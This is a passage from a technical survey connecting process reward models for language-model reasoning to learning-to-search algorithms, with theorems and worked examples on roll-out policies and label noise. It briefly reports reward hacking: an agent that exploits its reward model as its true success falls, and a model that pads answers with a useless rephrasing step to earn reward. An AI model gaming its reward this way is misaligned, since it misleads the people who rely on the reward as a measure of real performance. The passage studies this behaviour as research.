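where Yⁿ is the n-th completed sequence and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is real. In their experiments, the generator itself did the completing. If D returned 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, this formula would give Math-Shepherd's soft label.

Unlike a fixed answer key, SeqGAN's discriminator is repeatedly retrained, so a prefix's value can change even if the roll-out policy does not. The method worked well on short texts. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged about 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% for a generator with ordinary training and 60% for real poems.

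In *SeqGAN*, Lantao Yu and colleagues compare their method to Go and chess, where players give up an immediate gain for a later victory, and they cite AlphaGo. They do not cite SEARN, AggreVaTe or LOLS, but they do cite scheduled sampling, a 2015 technique that trains a network partly on its own earlier words instead of the correct ones. In *SEARNN*, Leblond and colleagues list scheduled sampling among the methods inspired by learning to search. *SeqGAN* may therefore have been influenced indirectly by learning to search through scheduled sampling, although it cites that work for a different purpose.

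SEARNN's own debt is plain from its name. Standard training of a recurrent network raises the probability of the correct next token and treats every other token as equally wrong. SEARNN instead gives each possible token a cost by roll-out, as SEARN does. In the version that worked best for translation, the network learns to match a target distribution built from these costs:

P(a) = exp(−α c(a)) / Σ exp(−α c(a′)),

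where c(a) is the cost of token a, the sum runs over all the tokens tried, and α controls how strongly the target favours cheap tokens. The costs train the network directly, with no separate scoring model.

Trying every letter at every position in a handwritten word of up to 15 letters takes at most 26 × 15 = 390 roll-outs. Leblond and colleagues did this, and errors fell from 2.8% to 1.0% of characters. Trying every word would take far too many roll-outs for translation into English, where the vocabulary has 22,822 words, so they tried only 25 tokens at each position. They still raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.4 to 28.2 in their best configuration. Trying 25 words out of 22,822 is a step towards Math-Shepherd, which tries only the step that the generator wrote.

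### Roll-in and roll-out for language models

Learning to search reached large language models under its own name in June 2023, six months before Math-Shepherd. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, train one language model with help from a second, which they call the guide. (The first author is Jonathan Chang, not the Chang who led the work on LOLS.) A prefix is only text, so either model can pick up a sentence at any point and finish it. Different divisions of the work produce different algorithms:

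| Algorithm | Who writes the prefix (roll-in) | Who finishes the text (roll-out) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | Learner | Learner |
| PPO++ | Learner or guide, at random | Learner |
| AggreVaTeD | Learner or guide, at random | Guide |
| D²LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD, later as in PPO++ | Guide, later the learner |

Wen Sun and others published AggreVaTeD, a version of AggreVaTe for neural networks, in 2017. In the 2023 adaptation, the guide finishes texts from many prefixes, and a value network learns to predict the reward the guide will get from a given prefix. The learner then shifts probability towards tokens with a high advantage under the guide. LOLS chooses between the two roll-out policies by coin flip throughout training. D²LOLS adapts it by using the guide first and switching to the learner once.

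Like a PRM trained on completions, this value network scores a partial text by how well a particular model would finish it. However, it works on tokens instead of reasoning steps, and its rewards don't come from checking whether an answer is right or wrong. The three tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone, writing a sentence from a given set of words, and summarising Reddit posts. For the film reviews, the reward came from a classifier that rates how positive a text is. The guide was the model the learner started from, with a sampling rule that leaves out improbable tokens.

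Jonathan Chang and colleagues say AggreVaTeD inspired their work and also cite SEARN, LOLS and SEARNN. Their paper also shares researchers with this earlier work, since Sun is a co-author and Kianté Brantley had worked on *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*. Wang and colleagues do not cite the paper.

### The explicit link

Setlur and colleagues explicitly connect the two fields. Their method trains a base policy on the final result plus a bonus for steps that make progress under a separate prover. They note that the bonus resembles earlier work on imitation learning, citing Ross and Bagnell's paper and the AggreVaTeD paper.

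The resemblance is close enough to write down. With π for the policy in training and μ for the prover, the bonus is

Σₕ E[A^μ(s, a)], with s drawn from the prefixes that the previous version of π reaches at step h, and a drawn from π.

The AggreVaTeD objective, as Jonathan Chang and colleagues state it, is the same expectation with the guide as μ, except that it averages over the steps, whereas Setlur and colleagues sum over them. For solutions of a fixed length, the two differ only by a constant factor. Setlur and colleagues instead weight this term and add it to the ordinary reward for a right final answer, because they want a policy that can go well beyond the prover rather than mainly imitate it.

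In an appendix, they credit LOLS with the idea of combining values from two policies to improve on an imperfect expert. They add that structured prediction is "vastly different" from their setting. That fairly describes the tasks, but the roll-outs estimate the same quantity in both.

The comparison with Ross and Bagnell also concerns only the progress bonus. Setlur and colleagues liken the labels in Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM to value functions in reinforcement learning and do not mention learning to search there. A reader has to combine the two remarks to see that the labels are costs-to-go with the sign reversed.

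The link is unsurprising here because Alekh Agarwal is an author of both this paper and the LOLS paper. This paper's acknowledgements also thank Liangchen Luo, OmegaPRM's first author, for help with code, infrastructure and data.

### What a missing citation means

A citation shows that the authors knew of a work and thought it relevant. SEARNN and *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* clearly build on learning to search, and OmegaPRM clearly builds on Math-Shepherd and AlphaGo. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that the authors didn't know of a work, because they may leave out works they know, forget where they met an idea, or learn it from a colleague or a textbook that gives no source. Math-Shepherd's reference list therefore can't rule out that one of its authors had read about SEARN.

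Still, the estimator need not have come from learning to search. Wang and colleagues cite tree search, which had used the whole estimator since 2006, averaging the results of played-out games. They adapted a known technique and credited its source, so "rediscovered" does not quite fit either. Most likely, both fields took the roll-out from earlier work on games and sequential decisions and adapted it to their own problems. If so, the shared estimator is not evidence that PRM researchers borrowed from learning to search, and they may have had to find out for themselves what researchers in that field already knew about bad roll-out policies.

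Later papers tend to credit the method either to recent work or directly to reinforcement learning. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with the Monte Carlo estimate and Setlur and colleagues with the advantage term. *AgentRM* (2025), on reward models for agents that carry out tasks in software environments, defines the process reward as a Q-value and cites Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan's 1992 paper on Q-learning.

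*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines a PRM as the Q-function of a policy. Its method is called AgentPRM, but it differs from the method in *AgentPRM* (2025), which appeared nine months later. An agent attempts each task several times. For every action at every prefix, Choudhury's method averages the final rewards of the attempts that took that action after that prefix. Each attempt serves as a completion of all its own prefixes, so no extra roll-outs are necessary. The PRM learns these averages as soft labels. The agent then trains to raise its PRM score while staying close to its previous version, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

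This restores the part of learning to search that Math-Shepherd leaves out, since every new policy generates new prefixes and new labels. On ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks, three rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. Within each round the success rate eventually levelled off, but retraining the PRM allowed further gains. Choudhury attributes the levelling off to the agent exploiting the PRM beyond its training data. He also tested whether a PRM trained on too few attempts is easier to exploit. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% late in training, while its PRM score kept rising.

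Choudhury presents the method as a form of actor-critic learning, in which one model acts and another estimates values. He appeals to conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, to justify keeping each new policy close to the last. Jonathan Chang and colleagues base PPO++ on the same algorithm. Langford later co-authored both SEARN and LOLS, and SEARN also changes its policy gradually, mixing each new classifier into the old policy instead of replacing it. Here the two fields have a common source in Kakade and Langford's algorithm.

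## Theorems on the choice of roll-out policy

Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper also contains the performance difference lemma, an identity that both fields use in their proofs. It expresses the difference in performance between two policies as a sum of single-step advantages. Most of the theorems below follow from it in a few lines.

### The performance difference lemma

Take two policies, π and μ, and let R(π) be the probability that π solves a problem from the start. Assume that every solution has T steps. Ross and Bagnell prove the lemma by switching from one policy to the other one step at a time. Let π_t be a hybrid in which π writes the first t steps and μ writes the rest. Then π_T is simply π, π_0 is simply μ, and

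R(π) − R(μ) = [R(π_T) − R(π_{T−1})] + … + [R(π_1) − R(π_0)],

because every hybrid in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

In both π_t and π_{t−1}, π writes the first t − 1 steps and μ writes everything after step t. The only difference is who writes step t. The gap between them is therefore the success value, under μ, of π's step minus that of μ's own step, averaged over the prefixes that π reaches. This is the average advantage of π's step under μ, so

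R(π) − R(μ) = Σ_t E[A^μ(s_t, a_t)], with π writing both the prefix s_t and the step a_t.

With L(π) for the expected loss, the version for costs is

L(π) − L(μ) = Σ_t E[C^μ(s_t, π) − C^μ(s_t, μ)],

where C^μ(s, π) is the cost-to-go under μ after a step that π chose.

We can check this with the cookie problem. The middling model solved it 60% of the time, and its advantages added up to +0.40 along the correct solution and −0.60 along the one with the slip. Suppose a second model writes the correct solution 80% of the time and the one with the slip the other 20%. The sum of the middling model's advantages, averaged over the second model's solutions, is 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20, which is the difference between the two models' success rates, 80% and 60%.

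In the lemma, π generates the prefixes and μ performs the roll-outs. Chang and colleagues note that the two policies can also swap roles. Ross and Bagnell build a second algorithm on the swapped version, in which an expert generates the prefix and the learner performs the roll-out.

The lemma also guarantees that if a developer samples several next steps from the completer itself and keeps the one with the highest success value, the resulting solver is at least as good as the completer. This holds because the completer's own steps have an average advantage of zero, so the best of several has an average advantage of at least zero. The argument fails if a different model writes the candidate steps, because their average advantage under the completer may be negative. Even if it isn't, the lemma only compares the result with the completer, which is a weak guarantee when the generator has 70 billion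 parameters and the completer has 7 billion.

### AggreVaTe's guarantee

If π is the learned policy and μ is the expert, the right-hand side of the lemma is the expert's cost-to-go after the learner's actions minus its cost-to-go after its own actions, at prefixes the learner reaches. AggreVaTe collects training data on these costs, so a policy that keeps them low in training also keeps its final loss low.

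Ross and Bagnell's theorem makes this precise. After N rounds, the best learned policy π̂ satisfies

L(π̂) ≤ L(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(C_max T log T / (αN)),

where π* is the expert and C_max is the largest possible cost-to-go. The last term comes from letting the expert write parts of the prefixes in early rounds. The constant α controls how quickly that stops, and the term vanishes as N grows.

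An action's excess cost is its regret when the expert does the roll-outs. ε_class is the smallest average excess cost that any single policy available to the learner could achieve on all the collected prefixes. ε_regret is how much worse the learner did, on average over the rounds, than the best single policy in hindsight. A learning method is called no-regret if ε_regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. With such a method and many rounds, only L(π*) + T ε_class remains in the bound.

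For a ten-step solution with a right-or-wrong loss, an ε_class of 0.01 means the learner fails at most ten percentage points more often than the expert. The bound grows only linearly with the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell point out that ordinary supervised learning, which never trains on the learner's own prefixes, cannot achieve this linear growth.

The theorem is most useful when the expert is good and the learner can act almost as well. On the narrow cliff road, no available policy can match the expert's driving, so ε_class stays large and the bound guarantees little. If the expert is poor, a guarantee of doing nearly as well is no use to someone who already has the expert's policy. The learner may do better than the expert, since the best action at a prefix may not be the one the expert would take. But the proof drops this possible gain, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

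### Rolling in with the reference policy

Chang and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold even when the reference policy is poor. They first showed what goes wrong with the obvious choices.

The first theorem concerns roll-in. In its example, the learner first chooses a or b. After a, it chooses c or d, and after b, it chooses e or f. The reference policy takes a and then c, with no loss. It never takes b, but after b it would take f, which also has no loss, whereas e is a mistake.

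When the reference policy generates the prefixes, training examples arise at the start and after a, but never after b. The roll-outs don't show the risk of choosing b, because the reference policy completes b with f, for a loss of 0. Since a and b have the same estimated cost, the learner may choose b. It then has to choose between e and f without any training, and picks e half the time. Its training costs are as low as possible, but its loss exceeds the reference policy's by a fixed amount, however many examples it is trained on.

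Changing the roll-out policy does not solve this. In a second example, the learner cannot distinguish a from b and picks between them at random. It still gets no training after b, whichever policy completes the output. Rolling in with the learned policy fixes the problem in both examples, because a learner that goes to b soon gets a training case there.

Math-Shepherd's fixed generators serve as the reference policy here. They make many mistakes, so the PRM's training data includes faulty prefixes, which a flawless reference policy would never produce. But the problem identified by the theorem still applies to any kind of mistake that a new generator makes and the old ones did not.

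### Rolling out with a poor reference policy

The second theorem concerns the completer. Chang and colleagues again use two decisions, a or b and then c or d. This time the learner gets the same input at the second decision whether it chose a or b, so it must choose the same letter in both cases. The reference policy always chooses c. In the table, the losses for the outputs ending in c follow their example, with its small number ε set to 0.1, and the other two losses are invented.

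| First decision | Second decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | 1.0 |
| a | d | 0.9 |
| b | c | 1.1 |
| b | d | 0.0 |

When the reference policy does the roll-outs, a costs 1.0 and b costs 1.1, so the learner chooses a. After a, d costs 0.9 and c costs 1.0, so it chooses d. Both choices have the lowest measured cost, so further training does not change them. The learned policy has a loss of 0.9. If it changed only its first choice to b, its loss would be 0, because it already chooses d second. The reference policy never chooses d, so its roll-outs cannot show that b is the better first choice.

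Multiplying all the losses by 1,000 would raise the missed gain from 0.9 to 900. Chang and colleagues prove that the regret to one-step changes can be arbitrarily large in this sense. With a right-or-wrong loss, this regret can never exceed 1.

Something similar could happen with step labels. Suppose a completer is bad at algebra and a word problem can be solved either by algebra or by trial and error. The step "let x be the number of apples" gets a low label because this completer seldom reaches the correct answer from there. A PRM trained on the labels would steer a model that is good at algebra away from its best method.

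LOLS avoids this problem by sometimes using the learned policy for roll-outs. Suppose the learner has settled on *d* and LOLS chooses between the two roll-out policies with equal probability. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 for action *a* and 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.55 for action *b*, so the learner switches to *b*. In this example, it will switch as long as the reference policy does fewer than 90% of the roll-outs.

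### The guarantee for mixed roll-outs

The third theorem covers LOLS itself, which rolls in with the learned policy and rolls out with the reference policy with probability β. Let π̄ be the average policy, which picks one of the N learned policies at random for each output. Then

β [L(π̄) − L(π_ref)] + (1 − β) Σ_t [L(π̄) − min_π E[C^π̄(s_t, π)]] ≤ T δ_N.

The first bracket is the gap between the learned policy and the reference policy. Each bracket in the sum is the most the learned policy could gain by changing how it acts at step t alone. On the right, δ_N is the average excess cost of the learner's actions, measured against a target described below.

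The proof applies the lemma to the first bracket, which turns it into a sum of costs under reference roll-outs. The other brackets already contain costs under the learned policy's roll-outs. Adding the two with weights β and 1 − β gives the expected costs under the coin flip, which LOLS trains on.

If the reference policy is optimal, neither part can be negative, so a small right-hand side forces both to be small. If the reference policy is poor, the first part may be negative, so the second can be large. For example, suppose β = 0.5, T δ_N = 0.02, and the learned policy's loss is 0.30 below the reference policy's. The possible gains from one-step changes can then total up to 0.34, so the learned policy may be far from its best even though it is much better than the reference policy.

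The right-hand side need not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the policy. The target in δ_N uses the best action for each roll-out policy separately, whereas the learner must pick one action for the mixture. In the table above, the reference policy does best after a, with a cost of 1.0, and the learned policy does best after b, with a cost of 0. These costs average 0.50, but no single action has an expected cost below 0.55. Chang and colleagues leave open whether SEARN, which can switch policies at every decision, has a comparable guarantee.

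### How long local improvement can take

A policy is locally optimal if no change to a single decision would improve it. Chang and colleagues' fourth theorem shows that the number of updates needed to reach such a policy can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

The setting has T decisions with two options each, and policies that choose according to position alone, so every policy is a string of T zeros and ones. The algorithm receives more information than LOLS does, namely the exact loss of every policy that differs from the current one in a single digit, and it always moves to the best of these policies.

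For T = 3, suppose the losses are 5 for 000, 4 for 001, 3 for 011, 2 for 111, 1 for 110 and 6 for the remaining strings. Starting from 000, the algorithm passes through 001, 011 and 111 before it stops at 110. It takes four moves to reach 110, which differs from 000 in only two digits, because both two-move routes go through a policy with a loss of 6.

A path of this kind must never pass next to a string it visited earlier, except the one it has just left. Finding the longest such path is called the "snake in the box" problem in combinatorics, and the path's length is proportional to 2^T. Chang and colleagues can therefore choose losses that force the algorithm along a path of this length.

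The construction does not work for Hamming loss, and it assumes an arbitrary starting policy. Still, it suggests that when methods repeatedly relabel steps with the current model's own completions, exact labels do not guarantee quick progress even to a local optimum without a good starting point or some structure in the problem.

### Any policy's advantage preserves the best solution

The PRM literature has its own theorems on roll-out policies. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyses what happens when a developer replaces the true reward with roll-out values and trains a policy to maximise them.

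If the new reward is the advantage under some policy μ, then by the lemma, the total advantage that a policy π collects is R(π) − R(μ) on average. R(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy that collects the most advantage on average also has the highest success rate, however bad μ is.

The result does not hold for Q-values. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-decision problem in which final answers earn partial credit. The first step leads either to B, where the possible answers are worth 1 and 0, or to C, where they are worth 2/3 and 1/2. The roll-out policy goes to B and gives the answer worth 0. From C, it would give the answer worth 1/2.

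| Solution | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better answer | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse answer | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better answer | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse answer | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on Q-values goes to C and earns 2/3 instead of 1. The advantages add up to the true reward in every row, because the roll-out policy earns 0. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using an approximate Q-function as the reward is "theoretically incorrect".

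The example depends on partial credit. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, each step fully determines the next prefix, and the policy can write anything. Then the solution with the highest sum of exact success values always ends in a right answer, if there is one. This is because, from any prefix where the roll-out policy has some chance of success, at least one continuation keeps that chance above zero all the way to a right answer, and its sum is higher than that of a continuation whose chance drops to zero and stays there. So the example does not apply to an ideal solver of maths problems. It could still apply to a model that cannot avoid mistakes, where 2/3 would be its best chance of finishing correctly.

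Using Q-values as rewards also lets a policy collect the same success value again by adding a step that changes nothing. When Setlur and colleagues added a strong prover's Q-values to the reward, their model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could solve the problem both before and after that step, so the step earned a high Q-value, although its advantage would have been close to zero. Training got stuck before finding a better policy, though one existed.

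Jia and colleagues also allow for errors in the advantages. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε_stat and training stops within ε_alg of the best policy for that reward, the final policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2H √(C ε_stat) + ε_alg,

where H is the number of steps. (The paper prints ε_stat outside the root, but since it bounds a squared error it belongs inside.) The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which any policy could favour a particular step at a particular prefix, compared with how often that combination occurs in the training data. Even with perfect coverage (C = 1) and five steps, a typical error of 0.05 allows a shortfall of 0.5.

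### Do step rewards add information?

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues raises the question of whether one needs step rewards at all. They study learning from a fixed dataset. From total rewards alone, a learner can estimate a reward for each step by least squares, and the error of the resulting policy values is at most of the order of

H^{3/2} √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of solutions, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted chance of failure and C measures coverage for the policy in question. Up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, final results are as good as step rewards.

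This equivalence is less favourable to language models than to settings where many histories lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach one spot by many routes. A language model's prefix contains its whole history, so only one route leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token generation, coverage of single steps becomes coverage of entire solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each step of a ten-step solution, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the whole solution.

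*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows a limit to the equivalence when the learner gathers its own data. The paper constructs two-step problems with a reward that depends on d features. The number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as d² if it receives a reward after each step, but exponentially in d if it receives only the total. The paper also proves that outcome rewards are enough when coverage is good.

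In both papers, the step rewards add up to the total reward. Human judgements of whether a step is valid do not add up this way, so neither paper measures how useful human step labels are.

### Why the choice of prover still matters

If the advantage under any policy leads to the same best solution, the choice of prover might seem unimportant. Setlur and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal for how quickly a model improves. In their method, the update makes a step more likely in proportion to the weight

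Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where π is the model in training, μ is the prover and α sets the size of the bonus.

When the model is its own prover, the bonus doesn't change the direction of the average update. The weight becomes (1 + α) Q^π(s, a) minus α times the success rate before the step. That success rate is the same for every step at the prefix, so subtracting it has no average effect, because the probabilities of the steps must add up to 1. The average update is therefore 1 + α times the one from training on final answers alone.

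Changing the prover changes the direction of the update only because each step gets credit for its own advantage and not for later ones. If a step also got credit for all the advantages that follow it, the sum would be the final result minus the prover's success rate at the prefix. That rate is the same for every step that could follow the prefix, so the choice of prover would not affect the update. This is why the prover can affect training in Setlur and colleagues' method but does not change the best policy in Jia and colleagues' analysis.

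A prover that almost always fails gives advantages near zero, since no step helps it much. One that almost always succeeds does the same, since no step hurts it much. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the range between the two with Best-of-K provers, which succeed if any of K attempts succeeds:

Q^{BoK} = 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K.

The table applies this formula to two invented problems. On the hard one, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time after a poor step and 4% after a good one. On the easy one, the rates are 30% and 60%. Each entry is the gap between the good step and the poor one.

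| K | Gap on the hard problem | Gap on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

No single K suits both problems. The row for K = 8 also applies to Math-Shepherd's hard labels, which are 1 if any of eight completions succeeds. These hard labels separate the two steps better than soft labels on the hard problem, but much worse on the easy one.

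### A bound that needs correcting

Setlur and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 is meant to say which provers help. They assume a small learning rate η, exact values for every step at every prefix, and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each of these steps. With α = 1, they state that one update raises the success rate by at least a constant times

η E[Var(A^μ) + mean(A^π A^μ)].

The variance is large when the prover clearly distinguishes between the model's steps. The second term is positive when the prover and the model tend to rank steps the same way, and negative when they rank them in opposite ways. On this account, a good prover distinguishes between the steps without ranking them too differently from the model.

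The proof contains a sign error, and the bound does not hold as stated. Suppose a model starts a problem by method A or method B with equal probability and succeeds 1% of the time after either. A prover always succeeds after A and never after B. The variance of its advantages at the first step is 0.25, so the theorem implies a gain of order 0.25η. The update shifts the model towards A, but this gains nothing because the model is no better at finishing A than B. Better choices at the later steps add about 0.02η, and this gain shrinks towards zero as the model's success rate does.

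The lemma gives the correct expression. For small η, the update changes the probability of each step in proportion to A^π + A^μ, measured from its average at the prefix. The success rate therefore rises by approximately

η E[Var(A^π) + mean(A^π A^μ)],

summed over the steps. The first term comes from training on final answers, so the immediate contribution of the prover is the second term alone. Separating the steps is necessary, because the term is zero if A^μ is the same for all of them. But it is not sufficient, because the prover must also favour steps after which the current model itself is more likely to succeed.

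This condition is stricter than the paper's. Best-of-K provers still meet it, since a step that raises the model's success rate also raises the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. When success rates are well below 1/K, the prover's advantages are about K times the model's, so the bonus contributes about K times as much as final answers do. Setlur and colleagues give the improvement as K².

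The correction weakens their theoretical case that a prover worse than the model can speed up the model's training, because that case rests on the variance term. It doesn't affect their experiments with such provers or rule out a delayed benefit. A model that moves towards method A may later learn to finish it, which is the kind of exploration they have in mind, but a bound on a single update can't show this.

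### Which assumptions hold for a PRM

The guarantees above assume much more than a typical PRM can offer. LOLS tries every action at a prefix. Ross and Bagnell also analyse a version of AggreVaTe that tries one random action and fits the observed costs by regression. With a no-regret learner and many rounds, its loss exceeds the expert's by at most

2 √|A| T √ε,

where |A| is the number of possible actions and ε is the excess squared error of the best available regression model. For a 20-word sentence and 40 tags, the factor in front of √ε is about 250. For ten reasoning steps with a million possible versions of each, it is 20,000, and ε would have to be below 0.000000000025 to guarantee a loss within 0.1 of the expert's. Math-Shepherd does not choose its steps at random either, so even this bound does not apply to it. At best, one could hope for a guarantee about steps that its generators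 are reasonably likely to write.

Setlur and colleagues' analysis also needs exact values, but they estimated each value from 20 completions, and Wang and colleagues used eight. The PRM then adds errors, which can build up over a long solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a sampler that picks each step with probability proportional to the language model's probability times an estimated value. In one example, a valid output may contain the letters a and b but not c, and the estimate is slightly too high after every a. The sampler never writes an invalid output, but it writes too many a's. An overestimate of 10% raises the share of a's from 50% to about 52%. This difference is hard to notice in a short output, but outputs thousands of letters long look quite different from the intended ones.

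A second example does reduce the reward. The estimated value is correct but arrives one step late, so it is the same for every candidate step and doesn't help the sampler choose between them. The sampler therefore does no better than the language model alone, even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two. Rohatgi and colleagues address this with a sampler that can go back and delete steps, so that a late estimate is still useful.

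The no-regret assumption requires repeated rounds of training. Wang and colleagues train once on a fixed batch, which doesn't produce the sequence of policies that the AggreVaTe and LOLS guarantees apply to. Choudhury's repeated rounds come closer to meeting this assumption, but Ross and Bagnell rely on learning methods with proven regret bounds, such as those for convex problems, and training a large neural network is not convex.

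A table with a separate entry for every step at every prefix is also infeasible. Setlur and colleagues point out that a language model's prefixes and steps form such a table in principle, but its size grows exponentially with solution length. A real model shares its parameters across prefixes, so an update that improves one step may make another worse. The example with the poor reference policy shows this effect on a small scale, since the learner has to make the same choice after a as after b.

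The performance difference lemma needs none of these assumptions and holds for any two policies, whatever their size or training, if the advantages are the true ones. The counterexamples are also more robust than the guarantees. When the poor reference policy does all the roll-outs, the learner misses the better start even though it tries every action and is given exact costs. The remedy in that example is a different roll-out policy, and neither more completions nor a larger PRM would correct the same fault in step labels.

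## What a handful of completions can estimate

Drawing more completions corrects one kind of error in a step label and leaves another untouched. Suppose a developer wants the label to be close to a target c, which might be the step's correctness (1 or 0) or its success value under some better solver. The completer succeeds after the step with probability p, and the soft label y is the share of its N completions that succeed. The average squared error of the label is

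E[(y − c)²] = p(1 − p)/N + (p − c)².

The first term is the variance, which comes from randomly sampling completions and shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second is the squared bias, which depends on how far the completer's success rate is from the target and doesn't change with N.

Step C in the earlier example was a correct but laborious way to start adding the numbers from 1 to 60, and the weak completer succeeded after it only 5% of the time. A label from eight completions therefore has an average squared error of 0.908 as a measure of the step's correctness, and unlimited completions would reduce that only to 0.903.

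If the target is the completer's own success rate, the labels are unbiased and all their error is variance. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly concludes that the error comes mainly from variance, while *SCAN* attributes it to the completer's limitations. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about estimating success values and *SCAN*'s is about whether steps are correct.

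### The noise in a soft label

The standard error of a soft label, its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/N). With eight completions and p = 0.5, this is 0.18. Halving it takes four times as many completions, or 32, and even 128 completions leave an error of 0.04. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, also point out that N completions can produce only N + 1 different labels, and that the noise is largest for success rates near 0.5. At p = 0.95, the standard error with eight completions is only 0.08.

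Sun, Li and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that the share of successes has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on N right-or-wrong outcomes. A better label therefore requires sampling more completions, using information from elsewhere or accepting some bias.

Advantages are noisier still, because each is the difference between two estimates. At p = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error of the difference is 0.25. In the cookie problem, the first step raised the model's success rate from 0.60 to 0.70. With eight completions before the step and eight after it, the estimated advantage of this helpful step is negative about 25% of the time and exactly zero another 19%. With the 20 completions that Setlur and colleagues used, the standard error would be 0.15, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 180 completions at each point. Neighbouring advantages also share an estimate, so if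 luck inflates the estimate after the first step, the first step's advantage will be too high and the second's too low by the same amount.

Label noise harms training less than these figures suggest. A PRM trains on many similar steps, and the score that minimises its training loss is their average label, so sampling errors in individual labels partly cancel. The completer's bias remains because it pushes the labels of similar steps in the same direction.

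### A hard label values a stronger policy

A hard label is, on average, far too high as an estimate of p. It is a single roll-out, whatever the value of N, of the stronger policy described earlier, which draws N completions and submits a correct one if there is any. The label is therefore an unbiased estimate of that policy's success value, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight completions and p = 0.3, this value is 0.94.

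Raising N therefore affects the two labels differently. The table shows the average soft label, with its standard error, and the average hard label for the weak completer after each of the three first steps: A (sound, with one multiplication left), B (contains a slip) and C (sound but laborious).

| N | Soft, A | Soft, B | Soft, C | Hard, A | Hard, B | Hard, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.10 ± 0.30 | 0.05 ± 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
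| 8 | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For soft labels, more completions give more precise estimates of the same three numbers. With eight completions, the mistaken step B gets a higher label than the sound step C 43% of the time, a lower one 17% of the time, and the same label otherwise. With 128 completions, B gets the higher label more than nine times in ten, so the extra computation makes the wrong order more likely.

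A developer who increases the number of completions, N, to get more accurate hard labels ends up evaluating a different roll-out policy. That policy gets stronger as N grows, until it can finish from any step. At N = 128, all three steps get a 1 almost every time.

A developer can use more completions while keeping the policy fixed. For example, if they draw 16 completions, the share of all possible groups of eight that contain at least one correct completion is an unbiased estimate of the best-of-eight policy's success value. If exactly one of the 16 is correct, half of the groups contain it, so the label is 0.5, whereas the ordinary hard label would be 1.

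### Between the mean and the maximum

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* defines the soft label as the mean of the N right-or-wrong results and the hard label as their maximum. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive a label that can lie anywhere between these two values.

They start from the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers but penalises the model for drifting away from its starting version. The weight of the penalty is 1/η. Under this objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each completion by e^{ηr}, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then rescales. The label for a step is

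(1/η) ln E[e^{ηr}] = (1/η) ln(1 + p(e^η − 1)),

with the average taken over the starting model's completions.

When η is close to zero, the penalty prevents the policy from changing, and the label is p, the soft label's target. When η is very large, the penalty is negligible, so the policy can put all its weight on correct completions, and the label is 1 whenever p is above zero. In between, the label is the success rate of a policy that has moved part of the way towards its correct completions, minus the penalty for moving. So η, like N in a hard label, sets how strong a policy the label describes.

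For steps A, B and C under the weak completer, η = 2 gives 0.72, 0.25 and 0.14, and η = 15 gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80. The formula increases with p for every η, so the order stays the same and the sound step C always ranks below the mistaken step B.

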